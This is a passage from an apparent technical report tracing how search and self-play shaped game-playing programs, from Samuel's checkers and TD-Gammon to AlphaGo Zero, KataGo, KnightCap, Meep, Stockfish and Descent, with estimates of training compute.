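Researchers used search to correct a value function decades before AlphaGo Zero. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, points to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which combined search with a value function learned through self-play. The program adjusted its value for a position towards the value its lookahead returned. In the late 1990s, KnightCap brought alpha-beta search into TD learning for chess. Training a policy to imitate a search, and then using that policy to guide the next search, seems to be newer. For this part of the method, the earliest precursor Silver and colleagues name dates from 2003. It used simple rollouts to label moves as good or bad, trained a policy on those labels, and then used the policy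 to play the next rollouts.

### From random games to Expert Iteration

Rollouts don't carry over directly to Go and chess. In a game without dice, a fixed policy always plays the same continuation, so a single rollout is enough to evaluate it, as Tesauro and Galperin note. But that one game is a poor guide if the policy is weak. Galperin also described the technique as tailored to games of chance.

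A Go program can get variety by choosing moves at random. Bernd Brügmann, a physicist, tried this in his 1993 program Gobble, which judged moves by the results of many random games. Gobble was given little knowledge of Go beyond the rules, and it played at the level of a beginner. The random games were nearly useless as examples of Go, but averaging them gave some information about who controlled which part of the board.

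Brügmann's program and the backgammon rollouts lacked a tree that grows towards the promising moves. Two papers supplied it in 2006. Rémi Coulom introduced MCTS for Go, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a rule for deciding which move to simulate next:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × √(log N / N(a))
```

Like PUCT, UCT adds a bonus for moves with few visits, but it has no prior. It must try every move once before it can compare them, a serious handicap in a game with 250 legal moves. According to Silver and colleagues, MCTS programs reached strong amateur level in Go, but their rollouts and move choices relied on handcrafted features. The PUCT rule adapts a method that Christopher Rosin published in 2011, in which a predictor recommends moves before the search starts. AlphaGo used a neural network as the predictor.

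In 2014, Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a network to imitate MCTS in Atari games. The search never used the network, so the policy the network was copying stayed the same.

Independently of DeepMind, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed Expert Iteration, described in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The method alternates between a tree search, called the "expert", and a neural network, called the "apprentice". The apprentice learns to imitate the expert and then guides the expert's next searches. They tested it on 9 × 9 Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board.

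Their experiments isolate several parts of the method:

- Imitating the search alone produced a good player. After training on 400,000 moves chosen by plain MCTS, the network without search won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied.
- Putting that network back into the search helped far more. The guided search won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. Doubling the number of simulations in plain MCTS won only 56%.
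- Visit shares were a better target than the chosen move alone. The two networks predicted the search's choices about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its training penalized it less for confusing two moves that the search rated almost equally.

Anthony and colleagues also compared Expert Iteration with the search-free self-play that had refined the original AlphaGo's policy network. Both methods started from the same network, but Expert Iteration learned faster and more steadily and reached a stronger policy. They suggest that search, by considering several replies to each move, keeps the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent. They measured training time in network evaluations, which leaves out the time spent on search rollouts, so the advantage in computing time may have been smaller.

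The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion with a handwritten theorem prover, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. A later version of MoHex was about 250 points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, and Anthony and colleagues do not claim to beat it. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. Their result matters because it showed that the loop of search and imitation already worked with far less, at least in a small game.

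### One Newton step

In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, the optimal control specialist Dimitri Bertsekas (2024) treats the 1996 backgammon program and AlphaZero as the same design. Both train an approximate value function offline, then improve on it during online play by lookahead or rollouts. He shows that the online part amounts to one step of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations. The method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess, solves the simpler equation, and uses the answer as the next guess.

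The equation here is the Bellman equation. Under the best possible value function, a position's value equals the value of the position after the best move, plus any reward or penalty from that move.

Bertsekas illustrates this with a simple control problem, and choosing easy constants makes it simpler still. An object is at distance x from a target. Each turn, a controller gives it a push u, and the new distance is x + u. The turn costs x² for being away from the target and u² for the push. The lowest possible total cost has the form Kx², where the number K satisfies

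```
K = F(K) = 1 + K / (1 + K)
```

The solution is K = 1.618. Suppose offline training has produced a bad estimate, K = 4. A controller that looks one step ahead chooses the push that minimizes u² + 4(x + u)², which is u = −0.8x. Each push removes four fifths of the distance, and the total cost of this policy is 1.708x². The estimate is too high by 2.38, but the policy's total cost is only 0.09x² above the minimum.

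Newton's method gives the same number. The tangent to F at K = 4 is 1.64 + 0.04K. Setting this equal to K gives K = 1.64/0.96, or 1.708. A second step, starting from 1.708, gives 1.6185, which is 0.0005 too high. The first step cuts the error by a factor of about 26 and the second by about 180, because a Newton step reduces the error by a larger factor when it starts closer to the solution.

A longer lookahead gives the step a better starting point. With two steps of lookahead, the controller in effect first replaces 4 by F(4) = 1.8, and the resulting policy costs 1.620x² instead of 1.708x². A longer lookahead can also produce a good policy from an estimate that is useless with one step. If K = 0, meaning that the estimated future cost is zero, a controller that looks one step ahead never pushes, and the total cost is infinite. With two steps, it pushes by half the distance, and the total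 cost is 1.667x².

This may explain a trend in Tesauro and Galperin's results. Rollouts seemed to cut the error by a larger factor when the underlying player was stronger, and Tesauro and Galperin suggested that the fast convergence of policy iteration could be the reason. The evidence is thin, since adding noise to the linear function weakened it but raised the factor, and the largest factor is the suspicious one.

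Bertsekas concludes that the online step largely determines how well such programs play and that offline training is secondary. The 2,130 points AlphaGo Zero gained from search support his claim about the online step. His claim about training fits the evidence less well, since the network alone nearly matched a full earlier program that had beaten a professional. His account also covers mainly what happens during play, where AlphaGo Zero and the published backgammon work are alike. In training, AlphaGo Zero made the result of each step the starting point for the next, while the backgammon work took a single step and discarded the result after the move.

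### When search makes a policy worse

Search can improve a policy only if the value estimates it uses are good enough. In the three-move example, suppose C is really worth −0.6 but the network rates it +0.6. The search will still give C 74% of its visits. The policy's true average value then falls from −0.108 to −0.452, and the network learns to play the losing move. Training can correct this mistake, because the program will now play C often and lose, which will lower C's estimated value. But the program has to reach such positions often enough to learn from them.

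Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, argue that AlphaZero improves its policy inefficiently. It begins every training game from the starting position and picks moves at random only early on, so it trains on a limited range of late positions. Each game also supplies just one result, however many positions it contains. They changed the program to begin many of its games from positions saved from earlier games or searches. In Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, the changed version got stronger with less training.

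Galperin warned in 1994 that rollouts would fail if the value function consistently did not account for some important strategy, since every simulated game would contain the same mistake. He observed improvement in every test but thought it would be hard to prove that the method always helps.

Even with perfect values, search can fail if it is too short. In the same example, six simulations never reach C. The target becomes 83% for A, 17% for B and 0% for C, and its average value is −0.033, down from the network's 0.036. Training on this target would teach the network to avoid C, the best move.

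Grill and colleagues list three reasons visit counts are misleading in short searches. When the search finds a good move late, it needs many more simulations before the counts reflect it. Counts are also coarse, since six simulations can only produce shares in sixths. And the target can't raise the probability of a move the search has never tried. They replaced the counts with the exact solution of the maximization problem, and the program then played much better with few simulations.

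Danihelka and colleagues designed a search that provably improves the policy, or at least makes it no worse, as long as the values of the moves it tries are correct. Such a guarantee is unusual among variants of MCTS, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The search randomly samples a few moves, without repeats, according to the network's probabilities, so even an unlikely move has some chance of being tried. For training, each untried move is given the average value of the network's policy. In the six-simulation case, C would be given a value of 0.036. A and B both had lower values, so the target would raise C's probability even though the search had not tried it.

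Danihelka and colleagues compared the two methods in 9 × 9 Go, with MuZero as the base program. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move in training. With the new search, it learned reliably with 2, although both versions used 800 simulations per move when their strength was tested. At least on a small board with a modern network, the loop of search and imitation can therefore work with far fewer simulations than the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero ran for every training move.

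## How much more computation did the new programs use?

The papers on TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero do not give a total for training compute, which includes the arithmetic spent on generating self-play games. They do give enough detail to estimate it. A self-play program spends most of its effort evaluating positions, so roughly

```
operations = games × moves per game
             × positions evaluated per move
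             × operations per evaluation
```

To evaluate a position, a network performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. It performs more if it uses the same weight in several places.

### TD-Gammon's training

TD-Gammon 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games of about 55 plies, and Tesauro puts the average number of legal moves for a roll of the dice at about 20. For the network, the best available figure is the 25,000 weights of an earlier version, which also had 80 hidden units and handcrafted features. One evaluation then takes about 50,000 operations, and the total is

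```
1.5 million × 55 × 20 × 50,000 = 8 × 10¹³
```

This leaves out the computation used for learning. After each ply, TD(λ) updates a running sum of gradients for every weight, which probably adds about 50%. The very long games at the start of training matter less, since even 5,000 games of 1,000 plies would add only about 6%.

Tesauro's reported training times provide a check on this method. The raw-board network had about 8,000 weights and played 200,000 games in two weeks. When learning is included, the method gives about 5 × 10¹² operations for that run, or about 4 million per second. This is plausible, since a workstation of the early 1990s could do perhaps 10 million per second.

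The same method gives about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations for the plain Go network of 1994, which trained on 659,000 games on the 9 × 9 board, assuming 80 moves per game and 40 legal moves per turn. By this estimate, Schraudolph and colleagues gave this network, their weakest design, about as much computation as Tesauro gave TD-Gammon 1.0.

### AlphaGo Zero's training

AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39 convolutional layers in its main stack. Each of the last 38 has 256 filters, and each filter applies a 3 × 3 grid of weights to all 256 outputs of the layer before. That makes 256 × 256 × 9, or about 590,000, weights per layer. The network applies all of them at each of the 361 points on the board:

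```
38 layers × 590,000 weights × 361 points × 2 = 1.6 × 10¹⁰
```

The other layers add less than 1%. For the three-day run, Silver and colleagues report 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. They do not give the average length of a game, so the estimate assumes 200 moves. Games played to the very end last longer, perhaps 250 to 300 moves, but AlphaGo Zero resigned most games once they were clearly lost. The total is

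```
4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10²²
```

Adjusting the weights took 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.3% of the total. The program trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, and learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it. The matches between new and old networks, about 280,000 games in all, took 6% of the total.

The 40-day run generated 29 million games and used a network with 79 layers in its main stack. Each evaluation by this network takes 3.3 × 10¹⁰ operations. If the run used the same number of simulations as the shorter one, its total is 3.1 × 10²³ operations. This is probably a little too high, because the program kept a table of positions it had already evaluated and could reuse the results.

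| Program | Games | Evaluations per game | Operations per evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, raw board | 200,000 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| Plain Go network (9 × 9) | 659,000 | 3,200 | 6,600 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | 300,000 | 1,100 | 50,000 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1.5 million | 1,100 | 50,000 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 320,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10²² |
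| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 320,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of such estimates, lists about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations for TD-Gammon and 3.4 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero. Both figures are about 10% higher than this report's estimates, if the TD-Gammon entry refers to version 1.0 and the AlphaGo Zero entry to the longer run.

The ratio of AlphaGo Zero's computation to TD-Gammon's depends heavily on which versions one compares. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used about 300 million times as much computation as TD-Gammon 2.1, and its 40-day run used nearly 4 billion times as much. Epoch AI's figures give a ratio of about 19 billion.

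### Where the extra computation went

| | TD-Gammon 2.1 | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1.5 million | 4.9 million | 3.3 |
| Moves per game | 55 | 200 | 3.6 |
| Positions evaluated per move | 20 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Operations per evaluation | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 320,000 |

Network size accounts for five and a half of the eight and a half powers of ten separating the two programs' computation, while the number of games accounts for only half of one. AlphaGo Zero played only about three times as many games as TD-Gammon, but it used far more computation on each position.

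The factor of 320,000 is the product of two others. AlphaGo Zero's network has about 900 times as many weights, and it uses almost every weight 361 times per evaluation, once for each point on the board. Convolution reduces the number of weights, which makes learning easier, but not the amount of arithmetic.

The factor of 80 for search also partly reflects the difference between the games, because it compares a search in Go with a one-ply choice in backgammon. A one-ply player in Go would have to evaluate about 250 positions per move, so AlphaGo Zero's search used only about six times as many evaluations as TD-Gammon's method would have used in Go. In chess, which has about 35 legal moves per position, AlphaZero's 800 simulations were about 23 times the number of evaluations a one-ply player would need.

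### AlphaZero's hardware

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks, to generate AlphaZero's games. They used 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| TPU-hours of self-play | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| Games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
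| Time per move | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Implied moves per game | 92 | 113 | 146 |

The last row follows from the others if each TPU played one game at a time. The search speeds support that assumption. In match play, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second on four TPUs, or 20,000 per TPU, which matches the self-play rate of 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds. The shogi figures also agree.

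The assumed length of 200 moves per Go game may be too high, since the implied length is 146. If AlphaGo Zero's games were that short, its three-day run would have taken 1.9 × 10²² operations instead of 2.5 × 10²². An error of that size hardly matters in a ratio of hundreds of millions.

AlphaZero's chess training took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, based on 92 moves per game and a board of 64 squares. The program overtook Stockfish after four hours, which is 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. NeuroChess used at most 20 workstations for two weeks. If each did 20 million operations per second, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, a twenty-millionth of what AlphaZero used.

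Playing takes far less computation than training. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and had one minute per move. A game in which it makes 46 moves would therefore use about three TPU-hours, so learning chess took as much computation as some 15,000 match games. Researchers need to train the network only once, and anyone who has it can then run it on modest hardware. TD-Gammon likewise took weeks to train but then chose its moves almost at once.

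### AlphaGo Zero on a supercomputer of 1997

The fastest computer in the world in 1997 was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories. It was the first to reach one teraflop, or a trillion operations per second. The table shows how long each training run would have taken at one teraflop.

| Training run | Operations | Time at one teraflop |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 8 × 10¹³ | 80 seconds |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 × 10²¹ | 300 years |
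| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 2.5 × 10²² | 800 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9,800 years |

A research group with the whole machine to itself for a month could have run about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a ten-thousandth of what the three-day run needed. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol halfway through the three days, so reaching only that level would still have taken the machine 400 years. Replacing the search with one-ply play would have cut the full run to about 130 years, but the program would have lost its source of better moves to learn from.

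As the first row shows, ASCI Red could have repeated all of TD-Gammon's training in under a minute and a half, so self-play runs much larger than Tesauro's were possible in principle in the 1990s. Neither Thrun nor Schraudolph and colleagues ever had access to a computer like it.

A machine would need about 10 petaflops, or 10,000 times ASCI Red's speed, to finish the three-day run in a month. Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011, within 15 years of ASCI Red.

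### ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Later programs show how much of this computation was necessary. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Its training used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or roughly 74 GPU-years, so Facebook's researchers had reproduced DeepMind's result but had not made it require much less computation.

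David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street reduced the computation needed. His program KataGo also started from random play, and in 2019 he reported that it had passed ELF OpenGo's final strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs of the same type. That is about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of what ELF OpenGo used.

Wu tested his main changes by ablation, which means retraining the program with one part removed. The table shows how many times as much training the program needed to reach the same strength without each part. These factors are approximate because the test runs were shorter than the main one.

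| Change | What it does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and score targets | the network also predicts who will own each point and the final margin | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | some layers summarize the whole board and pass the summary to every point | 1.60 |
| Go-specific features | inputs such as ladders and the number of empty points next to a chain | 1.55 |
| Varied search length | most moves get a short search, and only the long searches train the policy | 1.37 |
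| Opponent's reply | the network also predicts the next move by the other side | 1.30 |
| Forced exploration | the search tries unlikely moves more often, then removes the extra visits from the target | 1.25 |

The largest gain came from predicting the owner of each point, which Schraudolph and colleagues' network had already done. The 1.65 figure also includes the effect of predicting the score, so predicting ownership alone may have contributed less. Still, it is striking that a technique from the early 1990s, which DeepMind had not used, saved so much computation in a program that already had a deep network and tree search.

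The program varies the search length because long searches give better policy targets but leave time for fewer games. Learning the value estimate takes many finished games, since each supplies only one independent result. With a short search for most moves, the program finishes more games in the same time and still gets some good policy targets from the long searches.

The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. The rest must come from changes that the ablations did not isolate. One candidate is Wu's use of a small network at the start of training, which he replaced with larger ones as training went on. Early games are poor whatever the network's size, and the small network played them with little computation. The multiplication also assumes that each change helps equally whether or not the others are present, which may not be true.

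Part of KataGo's saving in computation came from knowledge of Go. Without the Go-specific features, KataGo would have needed about one and a half times as much training, and its ownership targets only work in games where players own points on the final board. But most of the other changes would work in other games too.

### A low-budget rebuild in 2026

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher formerly at Google, recently tried to match KataGo with less computation and fewer special techniques. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*, 2026) that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what took DeepMind a team of researchers and millions of dollars. Jang reports in *AutoGo* (2026) that his program won 77% of 104 games against a recent release of KataGo. With so few games, the true rate could easily be 8 points higher or lower.

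Jang tells the Dwarkesh Podcast that he could drop some of KataGo's techniques but that others remain very useful. He also tried hard to improve on the convolutional network by replacing it with a transformer, but could not, at least on a small budget. Leela's developers had much more data and computation when they switched to a transformer for chess.

Jang's AutoGo used about 3,000 GPU-hours by a preliminary count, compared with about 12,000 for the 2019 run of Wu's KataGo. But Jang's GPUs are several times faster than Wu's, so AutoGo may have needed almost as many operations. Much of the drop in price since 2019 probably reflects cheaper hardware. Coding assistants have also reduced the human labour. In Jang's project, the AI model Claude runs the experiments and Jang comments on the results.

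A more serious difficulty in comparing AutoGo with AlphaGo Zero is that AlphaGo Zero, like KataGo, was trained from nothing, and Jang does not class AutoGo that way. He recommends starting from games by people or by an existing strong program, so that the value estimates are sound before the search begins to rely on them. A program that learns from another program's games benefits from the computation that produced them, which its own GPU-hours don't include.

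### The 1997 calculation with a better recipe

Wu's GPUs could do at most about 125 trillion operations per second. If they sustained 40 trillion, KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years come to about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, which ASCI Red would have needed 56 years to perform. Dividing the three-day run's 800 years by Wu's fiftyfold saving gives too low a figure, 16 years, because he measured that saving against ELF OpenGo, whose run was larger. If Jang's GPUs sustained 100 trillion operations per second, AutoGo's 3,000 hours would have taken ASCI Red 34 years, not counting the computation used to produce any games it borrowed.

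Even with the methods of 2019, nobody could have trained a superhuman Go program from random play in 1997. Those methods would have made it possible only a few years earlier than AlphaGo Zero's methods. KataGo's training run would take a month on a machine of about 0.7 petaflops. In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to pass one petaflop, three years before the K computer reached the speed that AlphaGo Zero's run required.

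These dates are still too early, because they assume that someone already knew what to run. Silver and colleagues chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then chose them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. Wu could start from DeepMind's published design and compare his results with ELF OpenGo's, but each of his ablations still required another training run. A team with one month on Roadrunner in 2008 could have completed KataGo's final run, but not the failed and partial runs that went into designing it.

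## Would the older methods have worked with modern hardware?

ASCI Red was far too slow for AlphaGo Zero's training, but it could have repeated TD-Gammon's training about 30,000 times in one month. Yet nobody seems to have published a test of TD-Gammon's unchanged method, with its small network and one-ply play, on chess or full-board Go using modern hardware. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) comes fairly close in chess. Its network plays itself without search and learns from its own estimate of the next position, but an existing policy helps to choose the moves, so the program does not start from scratch.

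Most of the evidence therefore comes from programs that kept part of the 1990s recipe and changed the rest.

### KnightCap

Looking only one ply ahead works badly in chess, because the program cannot detect that it is about to lose its queen. In the late 1990s, *TDLeaf(λ)*, by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, combined TD learning with alpha-beta search in a chess program called KnightCap.

TDLeaf corrects the value function at the last position in the search's best line, rather than at the position on the board. Suppose a search returns +0.3 pawns, the value of the position at the end of its best line. After the players move, the next search returns −0.5. TDLeaf then lowers the value of the position at the end of the first line, because the first search's estimate came from that position.

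KnightCap's value function was a weighted sum of handcrafted features. Initially, every weight was zero except the values of the pieces, such as 4 for a knight and 12 for a queen. KnightCap began with a rating of 1650 on an internet chess server and reached 2110, about the level of a US master, after only 308 games. Its progress depended heavily on these initial values. When every piece began with the value of a pawn, the program started at 1260 and had reached only 1540 after more than 1,000 games.

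KnightCap played these games against people and other programs. The researchers also trained a version by self-play for 600 games, starting from the same good piece values. It lost to the version trained online by 11 points to 89, a gap of about 360 Elo points. If the server ratings carry over, the self-taught version would be rated about 1750, not far above its starting rating. Baxter and colleagues blamed the result on the lack of variety in self-play when a game has no dice. Online, KnightCap also met stronger opponents as it improved, because players on the server preferred opponents of their own strength.

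The same group tried TDLeaf on a backgammon network that ordinary TD learning had already trained for 270,000 games. Another 50,000 games with TDLeaf made no measurable difference. In backgammon, a value function that works at one ply seems to be nearly as good for a deeper search, which is not true of chess. Baxter and colleagues therefore added another explanation for TD-Gammon's success, that a shallow search is good enough to compete with people in backgammon.

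### Meep

KnightCap did poorly when it learned from self-play, but a later program, Meep, showed that a different learning rule could succeed without far more games. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, a 2009 paper by Veness, Silver and colleagues, described Meep. David Silver later led the work on AlphaGo, and his co-author Alan Blair had earlier joined Jordan Pollack in questioning TD-Gammon's success.

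Meep's learning rule, TreeStrap, learns from the current search without waiting for the next one. Suppose the value function gives the current position +0.9 but the search returns +0.3. TreeStrap moves the value towards +0.3 and makes the same kind of correction for every other position in the search tree. One search can supply thousands of corrections, and none of them depends on how well the opponent plays next.

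Alpha-beta search skips many lines of play, so it often finds only a limit on a position's value. TreeStrap changes its estimate only if the estimate falls outside that limit. If the search shows that a position is worth at most 0.2, TreeStrap lowers an estimate of 0.5 but leaves an estimate of 0.1 unchanged.

The loop resembles AlphaZero's, except that it improves a value function instead of a policy. If the new value function exactly matched the results of a four-ply search using the old one, a six-ply search using the new function would be as good as a ten-ply search using the old one.

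Veness and colleagues compared several learning rules in the same program. Every version used the same 1,812 handcrafted features, started with small random weights and learned by self-play, with the same time limit for each game.

| Learning rule | What it corrects after each search | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 250 |
| TDLeaf | the end of the best line, towards a later search | 1,068 |
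| RootStrap | the current position, towards its own search | 1,362 |
| TreeStrap with plain minimax | every position in the tree | 1,807 |
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | every position in the tree | 2,157 |

These ratings compare the versions only with one another. Even so, switching from TDLeaf to TreeStrap with alpha-beta raised the rating by almost 1,100 points with the same computing time per game, so the older rule probably lacked more than computation.

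Meep also needed little computation. A training game took about five minutes, and TreeStrap found effective weights within 1,000 games, or about three and a half days of play. If a 1995 workstation was 100 times slower, 20 of them could have done the same work in about 17 days. Thrun used up to 20 workstations for as long as two weeks. The estimate is rough, and Meep's best weights may have taken longer, but Thrun's hardware could probably have produced a self-taught chess program much stronger than NeuroChess.

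With weights learned from self-play, Meep earned ratings between 1950 and 2197 at the Internet Chess Club, which Veness and colleagues call weak master level. Its rating was about 150 points higher with weights learned from games against Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength. Meep's often-quoted score of 13.5 out of 15 against international masters is weaker evidence for self-play than the self-taught rating, because the paper does not separate the points earned with the self-taught weights from those earned with the weights learned against Shredder.

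### Giraffe

People chose the features for both KnightCap and Meep, and KnightCap used 5,872 of these handcrafted features. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) instead learned its features with a neural network that had two hidden layers. The network's 363 inputs included each piece's coordinates, how far it could move and which pieces attacked or defended each square.

Lai went back to TDLeaf, with λ = 0.7, but changed where the games began. He took 5 million positions from games between computer programs, made one random legal move in each, and had Giraffe play itself for 12 moves from there. He also spent a few seconds teaching the network rough piece values before self-play, because he expected training from random weights to take an extremely long time.

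On a 1,500-position test of strategic understanding, Giraffe's score rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000. It played at roughly the level of an international master, with help from a second network that decided which moves to search. TDLeaf could therefore succeed with self-play after all, at least with sensible piece values and varied starting positions. Those positions came from other programs, so Giraffe still had some outside help.

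Training Giraffe's value function took 72 hours on 20 processor cores. Even if those cores had run at their theoretical peak throughout, the supercomputer ASCI Red could have done the same arithmetic in about two days. Enough computing power to train Giraffe therefore existed in 1997, although the rectified units and the training algorithm that Lai used were not yet standard.

Lai later joined the team that built AlphaZero.

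### Stockfish and its small networks

Stockfish, the program that AlphaZero beat, has since become much stronger with a small neural network inside a fast alpha-beta search, a design that looks rather old-fashioned. Programmers developed this type of network, called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), for shogi before bringing it to chess.

The name refers to a way around the problem that had troubled Thrun. Each unit in the first hidden layer adds one weight for every piece on the board. An ordinary move only shifts one piece from one square to another, so the program can subtract one weight per unit and add another instead of recalculating the whole sum. With 30 pieces and 1,024 units, that takes about 2,000 operations instead of 31,000. The saving comes from the network's design and works on ordinary processors, without the special chips Thrun had hoped for.

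According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network added in August 2020 gained about 90 Elo points over the handwritten value function it replaced. The network had learned from evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, and those evaluations presumably relied on the handwritten function.

Stockfish's training data soon began to come from another engine. In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on Leela's data. The developers trained Stockfish 14 on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion positions of Leela data. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network re-evaluate them all.

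Leela learned in AlphaZero's way, so Stockfish's strength is poor evidence that 1990s self-play would have succeeded. That strength does show that a small network with alpha-beta search can use this knowledge extremely well. By version 16, Stockfish was winning most major engine tournaments, usually beating Leela in the final.

Stormphrax, a less famous program, is a better test of self-play. It uses a similar small network, which its author trained from random weights "from zero knowledge with reinforcement learning". Version 4.1 has a rating of 3484 on a list that ranks chess programs against one another, and programs of that class are far stronger than any human. Stormphrax's value function began with no human knowledge, but its search contains a great deal, including some 20 techniques for deciding which moves to examine and how deeply.

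Other hobby programmers train networks in much the same way. In a forum thread begun by Hamlen (2024), *Thoughts on "Zero" training of NNUEs*, the programmer Colin Jenkins describes the usual loop of playing games with random weights, training a new network on the results, and repeating. He writes that in the early rounds, each new network beats the previous one in every game.

### The same recipe in Go

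There is no comparable success in Go. Enzenberger's NeuroGo (1996) learned by TD self-play, but its network design included expert knowledge of Go. It later reached a rating of about 1850 on a server for 9 × 9 programs, roughly level with the best conventional programs.

RLGO came much closer to the method that had worked in chess. *Temporal-difference search in computer Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012) describes its linear value function, which had a feature for every possible arrangement of stones in every square region up to 3 × 3, nearly a million features. The program could evaluate about 500,000 positions per second. It learned from a million games of self-play and then used the value function in an alpha-beta search.

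| 9 × 9 Go program | Rating on the server |
|---|---|
| RLGO, one-ply search | 1050 |
| RLGO, five-ply search | 1350 |
| Best conventional programs | about 1800 |
| RLGO, relearning during the game | 2030 |
| The same, with alpha-beta search | 2130 |
| Best MCTS programs | over 2600 |

Looking five plies ahead added 300 points but still left RLGO far behind programs with handwritten knowledge. Relearning before each move helped much more. RLGO played many games against itself from the current position and adjusted its value function to suit that position. With this change it ranked above every conventional program on the server, but it also worked rather like the MCTS programs that remained well ahead of it.

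The difference between the games is partly due to the number of moves available each turn, but more to how much a search can settle. At its best, an alpha-beta search of a million positions reaches about eight plies in chess and five in full-board Go, and those three plies can hardly explain so large a gap. In chess, a few plies are often enough to finish an exchange of pieces, and the program can then count what is left. In Go, five plies rarely decide whether a large group will live, so the program has to rely on its value function to estimate that, and a feature that covers nine points of the board is of little use for this.

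In the early 1990s, Schraudolph and colleagues wrote that Go had too many moves for the search used in chess and that its long-range interactions made positions extremely hard to evaluate.

RLGO did not test the method that had worked for Meep in chess. Meep used TreeStrap to learn from the results of searches, whereas RLGO learned its general value function without search, as TD-Gammon had. Nobody seems to have published a test of TreeStrap in full-board Go. There may be an undiscovered way to play full-board Go well with little computation, but the results so far give little reason to expect one.

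### Descent

Quentin Cohen-Solal's Descent keeps minimax search and a value function and has no policy network, so it shows how far this older design can go with modern networks. The program repeatedly follows the line that currently looks best to the end of the game and passes the result back up the tree, assuming best play by both sides. Like Meep, it learns from every position in the tree. Cohen-Solal notes in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) that earlier programs had learned from whole trees only with linear value functions.

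*Minimax Strikes Back* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2020) compared Descent with Polygames, an AlphaZero-style program that Cazenave helped develop. Both trained on 11 × 11 Hex for 30 days. Polygames had more hardware and evaluated three times as many positions, but Descent did much better against MoHex 2.0, a former computer champion.

The researchers also used 8 × 8 Othello and Breakthrough, a race across the board in which each player starts with two rows of pawns. Each program trained for six days on one graphics processor. In both Othello and Breakthrough, Descent's networks from the first day won all 400 games against Polygames' networks from the sixth day.

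The researchers then played Descent against Polygames networks that had come first or second in a 2020 tournament. Each of these networks had trained on 100 to 300 graphics processors for five to seven days, while Descent had trained on about a quarter of one processor for 30 days. Each Polygames network had therefore used at least 65 times as much processor time as Descent. The table shows the share of games that Descent won.

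| Descent's time per move | Breakthrough | Othello 8 × 8 | Othello 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 66% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 46% | 94% | 79% |
| 15 seconds | 35% | 71% | 71% |

Descent's lead shrank as the thinking time grew, and in Breakthrough it disappeared. The setup may also have favored Descent. Polygames' default settings may suit large clusters better than a single processor. For Othello, Descent learned the final margin instead of just who had won, and its networks had a head start from about 10 million finished random games. The comparison includes neither chess nor Go, so it can't show that Descent would match AlphaZero at AlphaZero's scale. But it suggests that a policy network and MCTS are not essential to self-play learning in every deterministic game.

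### The programs side by side

| Program | Kept from the 1990s | Changed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnightCap | TD learning, handcrafted features | learned through alpha-beta search, preset piece values, outside opponents | about US master |
| Meep | self-play, handcrafted features | learned from the whole search tree | weak master |
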